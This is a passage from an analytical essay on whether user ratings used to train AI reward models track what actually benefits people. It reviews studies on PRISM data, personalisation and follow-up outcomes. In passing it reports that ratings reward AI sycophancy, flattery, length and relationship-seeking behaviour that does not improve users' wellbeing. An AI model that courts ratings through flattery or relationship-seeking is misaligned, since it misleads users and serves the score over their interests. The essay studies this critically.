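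Multiplying these figures suggests that the extra specificity accounted for about 2.2 rating points and the extra sycophancy for about 1.1. These are correlations, so the traits may not have caused the ratings. Specific advice is usually more useful than generic advice, and flattery usually isn't useful, but a rating combines the effects of both. There are exceptions, since a specific answer can be wrong and a user who has lost confidence may benefit from some praise.

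Length is just as ambiguous, because a longer answer may contain more information or more padding. Each additional 100 characters in a first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 1.6. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, much of the advantage of pooled tuning disappeared. Individual tuning kept a clear advantage over the base model, which suggests that it captured preferences besides a liking for long answers.

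The experiment also casts doubt on whether each user has one preference for a reward model to measure. In 31% of rounds, the model a participant rated highest was not the one they ranked first, although they gave both judgements in the same sitting. Ratings agreed about 72% of the time with how much participants said they would pay. But stated preferences matched behaviour, such as which model participants spoke to first or wrote to most, only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance with four models.

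### How much it helps to know the person

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used the original PRISM ratings, covering 29,347 responses and 1,396 people, to predict which of two responses a person had rated higher. A shared model with no information about the person was right for 65.8% of pairs. Adding the most helpful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while switching to a better shared model raised it by 1.11 points.

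The only personal information that clearly improved the predictions was what people had written about other conversations, such as that they wanted shorter answers. Information about people's demographics and experience with chatbots made the predictions worse.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless found lasting differences between people, especially in how much they rewarded length. If the weights people put on length follow a bell curve, the estimates imply that about 9% of people rate longer answers lower, other things being equal. These people are hard to identify. When Chen and colleagues estimated a person's weights separately from each half of their conversations, the two estimates were almost unrelated. Even simulations with lasting differences of the estimated size gave a similar result, because the typical participant had only six conversations.

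Participants rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average, but cautious phrases made almost no difference to how they rated a response, while length made a large difference. Counting phrases is a crude measure of caution, and most of the prompts probably didn't call for caution. Still, a reward model trained on such ratings would probably learn much more about length than about when someone needs a warning.

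Eldagla and colleagues found that deleting the personal part of each score hardly changed its accuracy, and they also checked whether they had too little data. On Community Alignment, even users with 200 or more comparisons gained nothing from a personal score. For new users with only five comparisons, adding a personal part made predictions 1.2 percentage points worse. But when they planted strong, opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The data were therefore enough to detect a large difference between users, though perhaps not a small one.

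A model can predict people's choices almost perfectly without having learned anything about what they like, let alone what benefits them. Eldagla and colleagues found an example in the published code for LoRe, an earlier personalisation method. The code stored each chosen response as ordinary text and each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the chosen response by its lack of brackets. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

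These three studies all use PRISM participants, so they aren't independent confirmations. Lee and colleagues, using a different method, did report gains from personalisation on PRISM.

### Two mistakes about small gains

Even if one score fits nearly everyone, that agreement is no evidence that quality is objective, because users may share a taste. The shared score can also combine benefit and bias. If one response scores 1 point higher than another, it could be better for everybody by 1, or worse for everybody by 1 with a bias of 2 in its favor.

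People's needs could also differ a lot without showing up as personal differences in the data, partly because prompts already contain information about needs. If the insulin user had written, "I take insulin. Should I start fasting to lose weight?", a shared model could learn to prefer the cautious response for anyone who wrote this. The need would make a large difference to the score, but it would be part of the prompt *x* and not of the user *u*.

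This probably happens in PRISM, where people wrote their own prompts. Chen and colleagues found that length mattered more when the prompt was long or the topic was controversial. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already have been partly personalised to returning participants if they raised the same subjects in the same style as before.

Preference data can also miss a difference in needs. Suppose the healthy user and the insulin user both pick the encouraging response 73% of the time. Their scores will be identical, so an analyst will find no personal variation, even though the response is good for one user and dangerous for the other. A difference in needs affects the scores only if it affects users' choices, and users can't take into account a need they don't know about.

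Averages can hide rare needs too. If personal information changed the right answer for one in every hundred pairs of responses, a model that used it perfectly would gain at most one percentage point of accuracy. Those pairs could include every case in which a user's medicine made ordinary advice unsafe.

### Following people after the advice

To separate liking from benefit, researchers need to find out what happened to people after they received a response. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) measured how good people thought advice was, and it calls for this kind of follow-up and for tests of whether preferences predict outcomes.

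Researchers could test whether people benefit from the responses they prefer by asking for each person's preference and then assigning a response at random. Comparing people who chose different responses would not be enough, because they may differ in other ways. Suppose 200 students say they prefer full solutions to hints. Half get full solutions and average 60 on a test a week later, while the other half get hints and average 70. All the students had the same preference, so the ten-mark difference measures how much full solutions lowered their scores. This is only an average, because no student can learn the same topic for the first time twice. Researchers could not ethically assign unsafe advice to insulin users, so for them they would have to rely on medical knowledge.

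Several experiments have already compared users' reactions with later results. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied 2,302 people in the UK. After a 20-minute discussion with GPT-4o about a personal matter such as their health, 75% reported following its advice, but it did not improve their well-being. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about well-being right after the conversation and again two weeks later. People can notice better sleep within two weeks, but they probably can't tell by then whether changing careers was a good idea.

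In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI that sought a relationship with its users put them in a slightly better mood than one that avoided forming one. The effect faded with repeated conversations, and people's psychological and social health was no better after a month. A reward model trained on mood after the first conversation would favour the relationship-seeking AI.

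People can also think highly of advice that doesn't change what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI or another person, or had no discussion. They judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but the three groups made similar donations. Advice that doesn't affect a decision can hardly improve it, although participants might still have enjoyed the conversation or learned from it.

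Studies of personalisation need a comparison group without it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked 992 people to discuss their relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Some chatbots used a survey about the person or memories of earlier conversations, and others had no personal information. People noticed the personalisation and found the chatbot more useful over time, but perceived usefulness rose just as much without personalisation. Personalisation also didn't change how much people regretted what they had shared or decided. Without the comparison group, researchers might have credited personalisation with an effect of getting used to chatbots. But the study measured how useful people found the chatbot, not whether their relationships improved.

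The link between ratings and benefit can differ between models, so a developer can't measure it once and rely on the result for every model. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, only the chatbot trained on simulated hindsight received immediate ratings that correlated significantly with how well customers' purchases served them. Training a model to earn high ratings can therefore make those ratings less informative about benefit.

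Simulating users is a doubtful substitute for following real ones. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant and read that person's actual conversations. It identified the participant's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 69% for the participants' own ratings. Newer models may do better, but a simulation that can't predict what someone likes is unlikely to predict what will benefit them.

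### Asking the same person again

Repeated judgements can show how much people's choices depend on chance. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses, then compared the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

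If each person had a favourite in every pair and picked it 80% of the time, they would make the same choice twice 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Even a perfect model of these people would then predict only 80% of their choices. The sample is small, but it suggests that some apparent disagreement between users arises because each user is inconsistent. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) used a more thorough design, in which people attended ten sessions over two weeks and answered the same questions each time about who should receive a kidney.

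Repeating a comparison averages out chance but not a lasting bias. If the insulin user never learns about hypoglycaemia, they will pick the encouraging response each time. The second judgement is more useful if they have learned something relevant in between, such as how an unadjusted dose affects blood sugar. If they then switch to the cautious response, their first choice probably depended on what they didn't know.

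But people can change their minds without correcting a mistake. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human next time, even when they had not initially chosen the AI and it had not supported them better. The experience changed their preference without showing them that the AI was better. Researchers therefore need to ask why a preference changed, and to include a group who get the same information without the repeated use.

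### Experts who know the user

Experts can judge a response before anyone acts on it, so they are especially useful when mistakes are dangerous. They would need to know the user's circumstances, as the judges did in the studies of health and financial advice, without knowing which response the user had picked. If doctors who know about the insulin prefer the cautious response and the user prefers the encouraging one, the user's score probably contains a large bias.

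Researchers could also vary what they tell the experts, giving some only the user's medical history and aims, and others the user's tastes as well. If doctors recommended a shorter explanation because they learned that a patient hates long ones, they would be counting the patient's tastes as relevant to what benefits the patient, even if only as one more circumstance.

Experts have biases too. In PRISM, people tended to see longer responses as more factual and informative. A hurried doctor may do the same, so the responses should be similar in length. Checking some of the experts' verdicts against later outcomes would also help.

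### What better data would not settle

Suppose researchers recorded the lonely user's mood, health and friendships for ten years, asked every few months whether the user still preferred talking only to Claude, and had psychologists review the case. Suppose the user stayed healthy and content, understood what they were missing, and never changed their mind. An objectivist and a subjectivist could accept every measurement and still disagree about whether a life with friends would have been better for the user.

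People would also disagree about how to combine outcomes. One response might leave a student happier this evening, and another might earn them five more marks in June. On the actual-preference view, the student could settle which response was better for them by saying which outcome they cared about more. An objectivist could reply that they cared too little about the marks. If the student's priorities changed over the year, someone would still have to decide which priorities to act on, as with the novelist.

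People could always agree about which response was better and still disagree about why. For example, no record of the King's Cross traveller's journey could show whether getting to York was good for her because she wanted to get there.
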